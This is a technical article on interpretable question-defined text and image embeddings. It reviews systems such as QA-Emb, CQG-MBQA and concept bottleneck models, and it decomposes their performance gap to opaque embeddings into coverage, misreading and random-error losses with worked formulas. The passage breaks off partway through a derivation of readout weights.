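# Separating missing questions from noisy answers in question-defined representations

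## What question-defined representations are and how far they trail opaque embeddings

A question-defined representation is a vector in which each entry answers one natural-language question about an input, such as a text or an image. The questions are the same for every input, so a reader can compare any two inputs entry by entry. Researchers in natural language processing mostly call these vectors QA-based or question-answering embeddings. They build them because the usual alternative, a long vector of numbers from a neural network, has entries that a person can't read. That is a drawback in medicine and law, where someone may have to justify a decision, and in sciences such as neuroscience, where interpretation is the purpose of the model.

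Oda, Chuang and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Text Embeddings Based on Hierarchical Questions*, use the example "A study shows that exercise is good for health." The answer is yes to "Is it about health?", no to "Is it about politics?" and yes to "Does it describe research?" With 1 for yes and 0 for no, the text becomes (1, 0, 1). A sentence about a new tax on cigarettes might become (1, 1, 0), and the two vectors show where the sentences agree and differ. Working systems use anything from a few dozen questions to more than ten thousand.

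The *answerer* is the language model, trained classifier or person that supplies the answers. Its answers are *hard* if they are 0 or 1, and *soft* if they are probabilities or averages in between. The *readout* is the predictor, often linear, that estimates the task's target quantity from the answers. An *opaque embedding*, used as the reference for comparison, is a vector from a neural network whose entries have no stated meaning. *Oracle answers* are the best available true answers to the same questions for the same inputs, for instance from careful experts. If an answerer misses that the exercise sentence describes research, its vector is (1, 0, 0) instead of the oracle's (1, 0, 1).

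### Predicting brain responses from yes/no answers

Two systems from 2024 are the starting point for most current work. A 2023 system, CHiLL, by McInerney and colleagues, had already used a language model to turn clinical notes into answers to questions written by medical experts. In *Crafting Interpretable Embeddings by Asking LLMs Questions*, Benara, Singh and colleagues (2024) introduced QA-Emb, which uses a large language model (LLM) to write the questions as well as answer them. They tested it on functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. Three people listened to more than 20 hours of podcast stories in the scanner, and the task was to predict their brain responses from the words they heard.

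Training QA-Emb means choosing questions, not adjusting the weights of a language model. For a candidate list Q, let v(x) be the vector of answers for text x, and let Y be the measured responses. The ideal list is the one for which the best linear readout θ makes the following sum smallest:

Σ ‖Y − θᵀv(x)‖ + λ‖θ‖

The first part is the prediction error over all time points. The second part penalises large weights, with λ setting how strongly. Nobody can search through every possible yes/no question, so Benara and colleagues used a heuristic, asking GPT-4 for questions with six prompts. They requested several kinds, including questions about general semantic properties, questions about properties that the neuroscience literature links to brain activity, and questions that complement an existing list, based on sample sentences. This produced 674 questions, such as "Does the sentence describe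 a physical action?"

Each question takes one LLM call. The input at each time point is the ten words just heard, and each of these snippets needs 674 answers. Benara and colleagues used two small open models, Mistral-7B and LLaMA-3 8B, to answer the questions and averaged their answers over two prompts. They then interpolated the answers to match the timing of the scans and added time-lagged copies, because the fMRI signal trails the words.

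Benara and colleagues pruned the question list with elastic net, a form of linear regression whose penalty drives the weights of redundant features to exactly zero. They then used ridge regression, which shrinks weights without removing them, to predict fMRI responses from the answers to the remaining questions. The regression predicted 100 principal components of the activity in each scan's roughly 100,000 voxels, or small volumes, and they projected these predictions back onto the voxels before scoring them.

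On two held-out stories, the mean correlation between predicted and measured responses was 0.116. This was 26% above Eng1000, an older interpretable representation with 985 entries based on word co-occurrence, and 5% above BERT, an opaque language model from the late 2010s. It was 7% below the best LLaMA-based model, which the researchers chose for each listener by cross-validation from fifteen combinations of model and layer. These differences are small in absolute terms, and the 7% gap is less than 0.01 of correlation. For one listener, a model with only 29 questions beat Eng1000.

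The number of calls is a practical weakness. To avoid it, Benara and colleagues trained one RoBERTa network, a relative of BERT, with 674 output heads that imitate LLaMA-3's answers in a single pass. Its yes/no answers matched LLaMA-3's 88.5% of the time on the test stories, but the mean correlation in that comparison fell only from 0.114 to 0.111. They attribute the small drop to each prediction drawing on many questions and snippets, which dilutes individual mistakes.

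### Thousands of questions for general-purpose embeddings

QA-Emb could aim its questions at one known task, but a general-purpose text embedding has to serve search, clustering and similarity judgements on texts its builder has never seen. In *A General Framework for Producing Interpretable Semantic Text Embeddings*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2024) found that questions written from examples were too generic for this purpose, because the answer to a large share of them was "yes" for almost any text. Their system, CQG-MBQA, writes questions by contrasting texts with one another.

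Sun and colleagues' method first embeds a large corpus with an opaque encoder and groups the texts into clusters. For each cluster, it gives an LLM some texts from that cluster, some from neighbouring clusters and some from elsewhere in the corpus, and asks for questions whose answer is "yes" for the first set and "no" for all the others. In their example, the questions must separate whales and dolphins from sharks, giraffes and eagles. "Does it live in water?" fails because sharks do too, and "Is it a mammal?" fails because giraffes are also mammals, but a question about echolocation separates the groups.

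The system then filters the new questions by having the LLM answer each one for a few fresh texts from inside and outside the cluster. A question's quality is the share of "yes" answers inside the cluster minus the share outside. The system keeps the best questions and drops any that are too close in meaning to one it has already kept.

Sun and colleagues estimated that using an LLM to answer 10,000 questions about the 8.8 million passages of MS MARCO, a standard search dataset, would cost about $245,000, even with the cheap GPT-4o-mini. They instead collected LLM answers for about 1,000 texts per question and trained a small classifier head for each question on top of a frozen text encoder. Embedding the same passages then cost about $41. The heads reproduced 96% of the LLM's answers, but this figure measures agreement with another model rather than accuracy. Because the questions were designed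 to get a "no" from most texts, it is also weak evidence that the heads reproduce the rarer "yes" answers reliably.

In this design, the answers also cannot contain information about the text that the encoder's opaque embedding lacks, because each head receives only that embedding and not the text.

The table gives average scores out of 100. The retrieval score is higher when relevant documents rank nearer the top of the first ten results, and the clustering score measures how closely the clusters match known categories. The sentence similarity score is the rank correlation with human judgements.

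| Task | QA-Emb-style questions with classifier heads | CQG-MBQA | Best opaque embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 17.03 | 30.30 | 62.14 (OpenAI) |
| Clustering | 29.02 | 35.48 | 43.07 (OpenAI) |
| Sentence similarity | 65.20 | 77.60 | 85.93 (AnglE) |

Contrastive questions clearly beat generic ones when the answering method stays the same. How far question-defined embeddings trail opaque ones depends heavily on the task. On retrieval, CQG-MBQA reached less than half of OpenAI's score and also lost to BM25, a word-matching formula from the 1990s, which scored 47.97. The worst case was matching news headlines to their articles, where CQG-MBQA scored 32.30 against 86.77. The scores were close for clustering medical preprints by their abstracts, at 31.02 against 32.70, but the gap was 18 points on a collection of newsgroup posts. An average gap for interpretable embeddings in general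 is therefore not very useful.

The retrieval and similarity scores come from the cosine similarity between two answer vectors, with no fitted readout, so a question about whether an article is educational counts as much as a highly specific one. This equal weighting may explain some of the shortfall, but it is unlikely to explain all of it. When Benara and colleagues learned a separate multiplier for each of 2,000 questions in a small retrieval test, QA-Emb still reached a mean reciprocal rank of only 0.45, against 0.77 for BM25.

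### What 2025 and 2026 added

Only some later work tries to close the gap. *LDIR* (Wang, Shen and Huang, 2025) replaced the questions with a set of reference texts and described each text by its similarity to them. Oda and colleagues kept the questions but arranged them in a hierarchy, so that a person comparing two texts can read a few general questions instead of many specific ones. Their most detailed level, with 13,914 questions, performed almost the same as a rerun of CQG-MBQA, and they present the hierarchy's benefit as better readability.

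A classifier head outputs a probability, and the builder must pick the threshold above which it counts as "yes". Oda and colleagues found that task performance peaked at a threshold of about 0.3. They warn that a low threshold may produce "yes" where a human reader would answer "no", so the threshold with the best task performance need not give the most accurate answers.

The question list became much shorter in neuroscience. *Evaluating scientific theories as predictive models in language neuroscience* (Singh, Antonello and colleagues, 2025) reports that 35 questions outperform existing baselines in fMRI and in electrocorticography (ECoG), which records from electrodes on the surface of the brain. Microsoft's project page, *automated brain explanations*, claims that the questions also outperform opaque models. If that held generally, question-defined representations would not trail opaque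 embeddings in this domain.

An April 2026 peer review on the page *Open reviews* (2026) gives good reasons to doubt the stronger claim. The LLaMA embedding was clearly better for one of the three fMRI listeners. The question model led for the other two, but for one of them the lead disappeared when the comparison used all voxels rather than 100 principal components. The opaque models also received only ten words of context, which the reviewer considers a handicap. In ECoG, the 35 questions alone were among the weakest models, and the competitive result came from combining them with features of the sound. The reviewer accepts "on par" for fMRI, which seems right. Benara and colleagues also used ten-word inputs and 100 components, so their 7% deficit may be an underestimate.

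The most ambitious attempt to write better questions comes from medicine. In *QIME*, now titled *Asking the Right Questions*, Tang, Lin and colleagues (2026) grouped 5 million paragraphs of biomedical literature into 2,500 clusters. They identified the medical concepts in each cluster using the Unified Medical Language System, a catalogue that merges synonymous medical terms. An LLM then wrote contrastive questions with those concepts in its prompt, and 8,855 questions remained after filtering.

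Tang and colleagues filled in the vector in two ways. The first uses a classifier head for each question, much as CQG-MBQA does. The second, which needs no training, embeds the text and the questions with MedEmbed, an opaque medical encoder. It then picks 256 questions that are close to the text but not too close to one another, and sets their entries to 1.

| Biomedical task | Classifier answers | Selection by similarity | MedEmbed |
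|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering | 43.61 | 44.90 | 44.58 |
| Retrieval | 32.15 | 41.10 | 49.37 |
| Sentence similarity | 61.88 | 79.66 | 86.99 |

When questions are selected by similarity, an entry of 1 means that MedEmbed places the text near the question, not that the answer is "yes", so the questions only appear to have caught up with the opaque encoder on clustering. In one of the paper's examples, the text describes a lung cancer patient with chest pain whose scan showed that the cancer had spread. One of the top-rated questions is about evidence of a bacterial infection of the heart valves or cardiac tissue. The question is related to the text, but the true answer is "no" because nothing in the text suggests an infection.

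So the 44.90 is little evidence of what correct answers to the 8,855 questions would achieve. The entries carry part of MedEmbed's own geometry, and a reader who treats them as answers will sometimes be misled. The questions are identical in both columns, so only the way the entries were filled in differed, and this changed retrieval by 9 points. Removing the medical concepts from the question-writing step, which changes the questions instead, lowered retrieval by 1.2 points with classifier answers and by 3.4 points with selection by similarity.

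### The same structure in images

Computer vision researchers developed this design earlier under the name *concept bottleneck model*, which first predicts human-named concepts and then predicts the label from those concepts alone. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, write it as f(g(x)), where g maps an image x to a list of concept values, such as wing colour or the presence of a bone spur, and f maps those values to the final prediction. In the terms used here, g is the answerer, f is the readout, and each concept corresponds to a question about the image. A user can also overwrite a concept value that looks wrong and see how the prediction changes.

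The training data contain concept annotations as well as labels, which allows three ways of training. In the *independent* version, f learns from the annotated concepts and g learns separately to predict them. In the *sequential* version, g is trained first and f learns from its predictions, including the errors. The *joint* version trains both at once on a weighted sum of label error and concept error, so the predicted concepts can move away from their annotations if that reduces label error.

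Koh and colleagues tested all three on photographs of 200 bird species with 112 yes/no attributes, and on knee x-rays with 10 clinical variables. They compared the results with those of a standard network that had no concept training. They measured error as the share of bird photographs assigned the wrong species, and as the root mean square error on an arthritis grade for the x-rays.

| Model | Birds: error | Knee x-rays: error |
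|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.240 | 0.435 |
| Sequential | 0.243 | 0.418 |
| Joint | 0.199 | 0.418 |
| Standard network | 0.175 | 0.441 |

The bottleneck lowered accuracy on birds by six to seven percentage points when the concepts kept their annotated meaning. It did not hurt performance on the x-rays, where the sequential and joint models did slightly better than the standard one. The x-ray result is not very surprising, because radiologists directly use the clinical variables that served as concepts when they assign the grade, so the list was close to complete before training. On birds, the independent and sequential models got an average of 3.4% of the 112 attributes wrong, or almost four per photograph.

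### One gap, two remedies

Suppose an opaque embedding scores 80 on some task and the answers to 500 questions score 70. This 10-point gap could come mostly from noisy answers or mostly from missing questions. If oracle answers to the same questions would score 79, the questions already cover nearly everything the embedding offers, and the builder should look for a better answerer. If oracle answers would score 71, a perfect answerer would add only one point, and closing the other nine would require new questions.

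The published results for text do not distinguish these situations. QA-Emb's 7% deficit may arise because its 674 questions miss something about language that LLaMA's vectors contain, or because the two small models answering them make errors on ten-word fragments. Benara and colleagues tested their answerers on 54 classification datasets with known labels. Accuracy was fairly high on average but near chance for whether a text is about mathematics research, because the models answered "yes" to papers from other quantitative fields. These tests used different questions and much longer texts, so the error rate on the fMRI questions remains unknown. CQG-MBQA's answers have been checked only for agreement with GPT-4o-mini. Both systems also use answerers much weaker than the models available in late 2026, so wrong answers could be a smaller problem today than these scores imply.

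A builder also can't tell whether questions were missing by adding more and watching the score rise. Two of the 29 questions that survived pruning in QA-Emb are duplicates in meaning. One asks whether the sentence mentions a specific location or place, and the other asks whether it references one. Both may have survived because two noisy answers to the same question are better than one. If so, the extra question improved the answers without covering anything new. To tell a missing question from a bad answer, the builder needs the score of the same questions with oracle answers, in addition to the two scores that papers usually report.

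## Writing the gap as a sum of measurable losses

A builder can split the gap into parts by measuring two scores beyond the two that papers usually report. All four must use the same task, test inputs and measure, such as the correlation between predicted and actual target values.

- E is the score of a readout fitted on the opaque embedding.
- O is the score of a readout fitted on oracle answers.
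- A∞ is the score of a readout fitted on the answerer's replies, averaged over so many repetitions that no random error remains.
- A₁ is the score of a readout fitted on single replies, one per question and input.

Nobody can repeat a question without limit, so in practice A∞ is an estimate from a finite number of repetitions. Adding and subtracting O and A∞ gives

E − A₁ = (E − O) + (O − A∞) + (A∞ − A₁)

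The first bracket is the *coverage loss*, which remains even when every answer is right. The second is the *misreading loss*, the score lost to errors that averaging does not remove, for instance because the answerer misunderstands a question every time. The third is the *random-error loss*, the score lost to errors that change from one repetition to the next. Misreading loss and random-error loss add up to the *answering loss*, O − A₁. The equation is true for any four numbers, because O and A∞ cancel, so the difficulty is in obtaining scores whose differences measure these losses.

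In an invented example, E is 0.90, O is 0.84, A∞ is 0.80 and A₁ is 0.76. The gap of 0.14 consists of a coverage loss of 0.06, a misreading loss of 0.04 and a random-error loss of 0.04. Repeating the questions could recover at most the 0.04 lost to random error. Clearer questions or a better answerer could recover the 0.04 lost to misreading. The coverage loss of 0.06 would remain even with a perfect answerer.

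Answering loss can be large even when the questions are well chosen. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) trained linear predictors for visual concepts and found that the concepts were often harder to learn than the classes they were meant to explain. The concepts for "bathroom", for example, were toilet, shower, countertop, bathtub and screen door, and all five were harder to learn than "bathroom" itself. Correct answers about those five objects would presumably identify most bathrooms, so O would be high and A₁ much lower.

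### Why the readout needs refitting

A readout fitted on oracle answers weights each question as if its answer were always right. If the answerer often gets one question wrong, that question should get a smaller weight, and a related question may need a larger one. Without refitting the readout on the answerer's answers, the answering loss would include the error caused by using the wrong weights. *Now You See Me (CME)* (Kazhdan, Dimanov and colleagues, 2020) likewise fits its final predictor on predicted concept values rather than true ones. In Koh and colleagues' comparison, refitting lowered the error slightly on x-rays and made almost no difference on birds.

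The inputs used for fitting also have to resemble the test inputs. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) describes a synthetic dataset of robots in which the concept missing from the list is known. A probe, a simple readout that tests what a representation contains, recovered foot shape with 99% accuracy when it was fitted on robots with foot types the model had never seen. Probes fitted on familiar foot types were only 30% to 90% accurate on the unseen types. The embedding did contain the information, but a readout fitted on familiar types would have made E look too low.

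### Bird photographs and a negative answering loss

Published results now provide values for most of the terms in the equation for CUB, the dataset of 200 bird species that Koh and colleagues used. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) first trained classifiers on the yes/no attributes that a human annotator had recorded for each photograph. The best classifier identified the right species 37.5% of the time. They then examined a concept embedding model, a relative of the concept bottleneck model that shows the user one score per concept but passes a longer vector per concept to its predictor. A linear readout was 52.2% accurate using the visible scores and 68.6% accurate using the internal vectors.

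If we use the annotations as oracle answers and the internal vectors as the reference, the coverage loss is 31.1 points and the answering loss is −14.7 points. The network always returns the same scores for a given photograph, so A∞ equals A₁ and the whole answering loss is misreading loss.

Errors in the answers do not themselves make the answers more useful, so a negative answering loss needs another explanation. One possibility is leakage, meaning that the scores carry information about the species that the true answers do not. The oracle answers could also be poor. A single crowd worker annotated each photograph, and sometimes marked attributes of a body part that was out of view. For this reason, Saralajew and colleagues treat 37% as the centre of a reference band rather than an upper bound. Because O is subtracted in the coverage loss and added in the answering loss, an oracle score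 that is five points too low makes the coverage loss five points too large and the answering loss five points too small. The total stays the same, so it does not reveal the error.

The format of the answers also matters, because the annotations are hard answers and the model's scores are soft. When Saralajew and colleagues converted the scores to hard answers, the 52.2% fell to 38.8%, close to the oracle's 37.5%. The same conversion lowered an ordinary concept bottleneck model only from 57.2% to 52.1%, so matching the formats does not always remove the negative term.

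Coverage loss can also be misleadingly negative when the labels treated as oracle answers identify the species. Most work on CUB uses attribute labels that Koh and colleagues derived by majority vote, which gives every photograph of a species the same list of attributes. Each species has its own list, so a lookup table from lists to species would score 100%, far above any embedding in the audit. But these labels are not oracle answers to questions about a photograph, because they describe the typical member of its species. They agree with the annotations of individual photographs on only about 82% of image–concept pairs.

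### What coverage loss includes besides missing questions

Some of E − O may come from the yes/no format rather than from missing questions. A text devoted to a drug's side effects and a text that mentions them in one sentence both get a 1 for "Does the text mention side effects?" *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, 2026) defines a concept as a function from inputs to the whole interval from 0 to 1, so that it can express degree. Oracle answers could also express degree if experts rated each text from 0 to 4 and the builder divided by 4. If O rises when these ratings replace the yes/no answers, the increase measures the loss from the yes/no format.

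The ratings have to measure how well the text fits the description, not how uncertain the model is. A language model's probability of 0.5 may mean that the text half fits, or that the model is uncertain whether it fits. Benara and colleagues found that using probabilities from their distilled network instead of its yes/no answers raised the mean correlation from 0.111 to 0.113. All of the increase came from one of the three listeners, whose correlation rose from 0.132 to 0.142, while another's fell slightly. This is weak evidence about the value of graded answers in general, and it provides no evidence about graded answers from the oracle.

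The other complication is that a linear readout can't make the effect of one answer depend on another, because it only adds up its inputs. Suppose we want to predict whether a reviewer liked a film, and the questions are "Does the review use positive words?" and "Is it sarcastic?" Positive words indicate a good opinion if the review is sincere and a bad one if it is sarcastic. If all four combinations of answers are equally common and the rule has no exceptions, neither answer correlates with the opinion on its own. The best linear regression then predicts the same value for every review, even though the two answers together determine the opinion.

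*On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and colleagues, 2019) gives the general version. The target is the exclusive-or of m independent yes/no concepts, each with probability one half, so it flips whenever any one concept flips. It can be predicted perfectly from all m concepts but only guessed from any m − 1 of them. A linear regression would fail in both cases, so it could not show whether a concept was missing.

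A builder can separate these effects by keeping the oracle answers and changing one thing at a time. In the invented example, O might rise from 0.84 to 0.87 with graded answers, and then to 0.88 with a small neural network as the readout. The yes/no format would then account for 0.03 of the original loss and the linear readout for 0.01. The embedding must get the stronger readout too. If that raises E from 0.90 to 0.91, the coverage loss under the new conditions is 0.03, down from 0.06.

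On CUB, a stronger readout helped only slightly when Saralajew and colleagues compared logistic regression with a two-layer neural network and boosted decision trees on the annotated attributes. A builder can sometimes add a question instead of using a stronger readout. In the film example, a neural network would remove the loss, but so would asking "Did the reviewer like the film?", which keeps the readout linear and easy to interpret.

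### Where misreading ends and random error begins

A∞ is undefined until the builder decides what changes between repetitions. A language model that always picks its most likely reply normally gives the same answer to the same prompt. If the builder only repeats that prompt, A∞ equals A₁ and the random-error loss is zero, however bad the answers are.

Suppose the model counts vaccination as a "treatment" under one wording of a question but not under another. If every repetition uses the first wording, they all contain the same mistake, which belongs to the misreading loss. If the wording varies, the mistake appears in only some repetitions, and part of it moves into the random-error loss. Varying the model has a similar effect on mistakes specific to one model, but a misunderstanding shared by all the models stays in A∞. A builder therefore needs to state what varied and draw the single replies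 for A₁ from the same mixture of wordings and models. Averaging over two models and two prompts slightly improved QA-Emb, and its published score lies between A₁ and A∞ for that mixture.

Averaging also turns hard yes/no answers into graded ones. If a model says "yes" in seven of ten repetitions, the averaged answer is 0.7. Borderline texts tend to get intermediate values, so A∞ can contain information about degree that hard oracle answers lack. Comparing A∞ with hard oracle answers may then make the misreading loss look too small or even negative. Comparing it with graded oracle answers is fairer.

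### The embedding is a reference, not a ceiling

With BERT as the reference, QA-Emb's gap is about −0.006, and with the best LLaMA model it is about 0.009. Both figures are correct, and the questions and answers are the same in both cases. Only the coverage loss contains E, so changing the reference embedding does not affect the misreading or random-error losses. A coverage loss of zero means that the questions do as well as the chosen reference embedding, and the loss could become positive with a better one.

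Oracle answers can legitimately outperform an embedding. The embedding may contain the relevant information in a form that a linear readout can't use, while the answer to a well-chosen question gives it directly. With few training examples, it is also easier to fit a readout to a short list of answers than to thousands of embedding entries. Small differences in either direction can be sampling error.

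In computer vision, a common reference is a linear probe on the same image encoder that supplies the concept scores. This controls for the quality of the encoder, but Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* that many recent models are themselves linear probes in two steps. These models compute the concept scores as W_c z, where z is the encoder's embedding and W_c is a matrix, and then predict the class as W_f W_c z, where the product W_f W_c is a single matrix. If there are at least as many linearly independent concept scores as embedding entries, the readout can undo the first step completely.

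Tapli and colleagues replaced the concepts with random strings of letters, and the models still scored above 85% on a 100-class image dataset. In this design, a small gap to the linear probe is therefore not evidence about the quality of the concepts. Oracle answers would expose the problem, since nobody could give true answers to "hboxpfschan". As a remedy, Tapli and colleagues propose a nonlinear layer in the network that predicts the concept scores.

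### Noise in the target

Even a perfect representation can't predict measurement noise. Let the target be Y = S + N, where S depends on the input and N is noise unrelated to it. For any prediction P made from the input,

corr(P, Y) = corr(P, S) × √(Var S / Var Y)

The noise is uncorrelated with P, so it leaves the covariance unchanged and only increases the variance of the target. The square root of that variance is the same for every prediction, so noise multiplies E, O, A∞ and A₁ by the same factor.

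If the factor is 0.5, the scores in the invented example become 0.45, 0.42, 0.40 and 0.38. The losses fall to 0.03, 0.02 and 0.02, but coverage loss still accounts for 43% of the gap. This is why the difference of less than 0.01 between QA-Emb and the best LLaMA model is hard to judge in absolute terms when fMRI measurements are noisy. The 7% deficit is more informative, but it is still approximate because each voxel has its own noise level and cleaner voxels count for more in the average.

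The rule applies to noise in the test targets. Noise in the training targets also makes the readouts worse, and it may harm some more than others, because a readout with thousands of inputs can overfit more easily than one with thirty.

Accuracy behaves a little differently, because label noise changes the ratio of two accuracies. If there are two classes and a share ε of the test labels is flipped at random, an accuracy of a becomes ε + (1 − 2ε)a. The difference between accuracy and one half is multiplied by 1 − 2ε for every predictor, so ratios of these differences stay the same.

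### What the embedding adds once the answers are known

E and O can be equal even when the answers and the embedding predict different things. Suppose the target is the sum of two independent parts with equal variance, and that the oracle answers determine the first part and the embedding determines the second. Each explains half of the variance, so R² (the share of variance explained) is 0.5 for both and the coverage loss is zero, even though no question covers the second part.

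A more precise treatment starts from a definition of information that takes the readout into account. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, begin with a set V of predictors that someone is able to use, for example all linear ones. They define

H_V(Y | X) = the smallest expected value of −log f[x](y) over all f in V

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X)

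Here f[x](y) is the probability that the predictor f assigns to the true value y after seeing x, and ∅ means that it sees no input. The second quantity, *predictive V-information*, is how much X can improve prediction by predictors in V. It is never negative, because Xu and colleagues require V to contain predictors that ignore X. If V contains every possible predictor, V-information equals Shannon's mutual information. For linear predictors with normally distributed errors of fixed variance, it equals R² times the total variance of the target, so comparing R² values for linear readouts already compares V-information.

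Processing can increase V-information, but it can't increase Shannon's mutual information. For example, someone with unlimited computing power can get the same information from an encrypted message as from its decrypted text, but an ordinary reader can use only the decrypted text. *Data Checklist* (2024) notes that in machine learning, features can likewise make existing information more usable without creating any. Answering a question about a text is this kind of processing, so a negative coverage loss isn't necessarily a mistake.

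Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, extended the theory to ask what a representation adds to a baseline. Write o for the vector of oracle answers and e for the embedding. The information that the embedding adds is

I_V(e → Y | o) = H_V(Y | o) − H_V(Y | o, e)

To estimate it, a builder fits one readout on the oracle answers alone and another on the answers and the embedding side by side, and subtracts the first score from the second. In the example above, R² rises from 0.5 to 1, so the embedding adds 0.5. Writing out the definitions also shows what the plain difference measures:

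I_V(e → Y) − I_V(o → Y) = I_V(e → Y | o) − I_V(o → Y | e)

Coverage loss, measured in these units, is therefore what the embedding adds to the answers minus what the answers add to the embedding. The first of these quantities is more useful to a builder looking for missing questions. It must be computed with oracle answers, because with the answerer's replies it would also include what the embedding adds by correcting wrong answers.

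Hewitt and colleagues show that the distinction matters in practice by measuring how much each layer of ELMo, an older language model, adds to a context-free word vector when predicting a word's part of speech. Plain subtraction gave 0.20 bits for the first contextual layer and 0.16 for the second. Giving the probe the word vector as well raised these to 0.22 and 0.20, so half of the second layer's apparent deficit was information that the word vector already supplied.

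The *completeness score* of Yeh and colleagues is an older answer to a similar question. For a set of concepts and a trained classifier, they define it as

(best accuracy from the concept scores − a_r) / (accuracy of the classifier − a_r)

where a_r is the accuracy of random guessing. The score is 0 if the concepts are no better than guessing and 1 if they do as well as the classifier. Yeh and colleagues use a small neural network to map the concept scores back into one of the classifier's layers, and let the classifier's remaining layers make the prediction. They can also drop the classifier's layers and predict the labels directly, which comes closer to O.

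*An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* (2024) gives a formula for the best accuracy possible when predicting a classifier's yes/no output from a single yes/no concept, so there is no need to train a network. This accuracy is achieved by guessing the classifier's more common prediction for each answer. If the classifier predicts "yes" for 90% of inputs with the concept and "no" for 70% of inputs without it, and both groups are equally large, the best accuracy is 80%.

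Completeness usefully subtracts chance, but it does not separate missing concepts from bad concept scores. On CUB, where guessing gives 0.5% accuracy, the annotated attributes have a completeness of about 0.54 relative to the concept embedding model's internal vectors. The model's visible scores for the same attributes have a completeness of about 0.76. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (2022) suggests that users label additional concepts if completeness is too low, which is good advice only if the existing concept scores are accurate.

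Kůr and colleagues restate completeness as the smallest error any predictor can achieve when reproducing a model's output from the concepts. They also prove that if a decoder can rebuild the embedding from the concepts with error r, and the model's output changes by at most L times as much as the embedding does, then the completeness error is at most L × r. The argument also works for oracle answers, and it helps with general-purpose embeddings, where the builder doesn't know the task in advance. Good reconstruction guarantees that little is missing for any readout that is not too sensitive. Poor reconstruction is harder to interpret, because an embedding may contain details the eventual task does not need, such as the length or layout of a text.

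## How much predictive power wrong answers cost

Answering loss depends on how common "yes" is, as well as on the share of wrong answers. An answerer with 96% accuracy on a question where "yes" is rare can lose more predictive power than one with 88.5% accuracy on a balanced question. For a single question, a builder can calculate the loss from the error rates. With many questions, the loss also depends on how the errors are distributed, which researchers have studied by deliberately corrupting labels.

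### One question with known error rates

Let T be the true answer to a yes/no question, Z the recorded answer and Y the target, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. *Sensitivity* is the share of true "yes" cases that the answerer records as "yes", and *specificity* is the share of true "no" cases that it records as "no". The average of Z is 1 − specificity when T = 0 and sensitivity when T = 1, so the two averages differ by sensitivity + specificity − 1.

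Now suppose that, among inputs with the same true answer, the errors are unrelated to the target. Z can then covary with Y only through T, so

cov(Z, Y) = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × cov(T, Y)

The multiplier is 1 for a perfect answerer and 0 for one that ignores the text, whether it flips a coin or always answers "no".

Errors also change how often "yes" appears, which affects the correlation. If the true yes-rate is p and the recorded yes-rate is q, the two answers have variances p(1 − p) and q(1 − q). Dividing by the standard deviations gives

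corr(Z, Y) = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × √(p(1 − p) / (q(1 − q))) × corr(T, Y)

The factor in front of corr(T, Y) is the correlation between the recorded and the true answers. If the answerer errs at the same rate e whether the true answer is "yes" or "no", then sensitivity + specificity − 1 becomes 1 − 2e, and q = p + e − 2ep.

The error rates in the table's two cases come from the agreement figures for QA-Emb's distilled network (88.5%) and CQG-MBQA's classifier heads (96%), treated as if they were accuracies. The yes-rates are assumptions.

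| | Balanced question | Rare "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| True yes-rate p | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Error rate e | 0.115 | 0.04 |
| Recorded yes-rate q | 0.50 | 0.086 |
| 1 − 2e | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| √(p(1 − p) / (q(1 − q))) | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| Share of the correlation that remains | 0.77 | 0.72 |

The answerer for the rare question makes about a third as many errors as the one for the balanced question, but its answers keep less of the correlation. Out of 1,000 texts, 50 have the true answer "yes" to the rare question, and the answerer finds 48 of them. It also records "yes" for 38 of the 950 other texts, so only 56% of its "yes" answers are right. On its own, the rare question would explain 51% of the variance that the true answers explain, compared with 59% for the balanced question.

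Accuracy is a poor summary for rare answers because an answerer that always replies "no" would be 95% accurate here and have no predictive value. At 96% accuracy, the share of the correlation that remains depends on which answers are wrong. It is 0.73 if every error is a false "yes", but 0.44 if every error is a missed "yes", because the answerer then finds only 10 of the 50 true cases. Builders should report each question's sensitivity, specificity and yes-rate.

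The weight in a linear readout can shrink even more than the correlation. With a single question, the weight equals the covariance divided by the variance of the recorded answer. In the rare case, it falls to 0.56 of its value with true answers, so anyone who reads it as the effect of the property would underestimate that effect by 44%. Psychologists adjust correlations for this kind of shrinkage with a *correction for attenuation*, which requires an estimate of reliability.

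### A limit for every readout

The correlation formula covers linear prediction, but a more flexible readout can't undo random flips either. Suppose that the answerer flips each true answer with probability e, independently of everything else. A result from information theory, the *strong data-processing inequality*, then gives

I(Z; Y) ≤ (1 − 2e)² × I(T; Y)

where I is Shannon's mutual information. At most 59% of the information about the target remains when e = 0.115, and at most 85% when e = 0.04.

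These are upper limits on the share of information that remains, so the loss can be larger. When the answer and the target are only weakly related, that share is approximately the square of the correlation factor. It is about 59% for the balanced question, just under the limit, but only 51% for the rare one.

The limit becomes looser with more questions. If the answers to k questions are flipped independently, each with probability e, the recorded answers together contain at most 1 − (1 − (1 − 2e)²)^k times the information in the true answers. For five questions with e = 0.115, this is 99%. Five noisy answers may keep less than that, but the limit allows for the possibility that some answers make up for errors in others.

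### How errors change the weights of other questions

Suppose a target depends only on whether a text describes research. The list also includes a question about whether the text contains a percentage, which is easier to answer. Each question's true answer is "yes" for half of the texts, and the two true answers agree for 80% of the texts, so their correlation is r = 0.6. The answerer never gets the percentage question wrong but has an error rate of e on the research question.

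With true answers, a linear readout would give the percentage question a weight of zero. With recorded answers, and writing a for 1 − 2e, the best weights are

research: a(1 − r²) / (1 − a²r²)

percentage: r(1 − a²) / (1 − a²r²)

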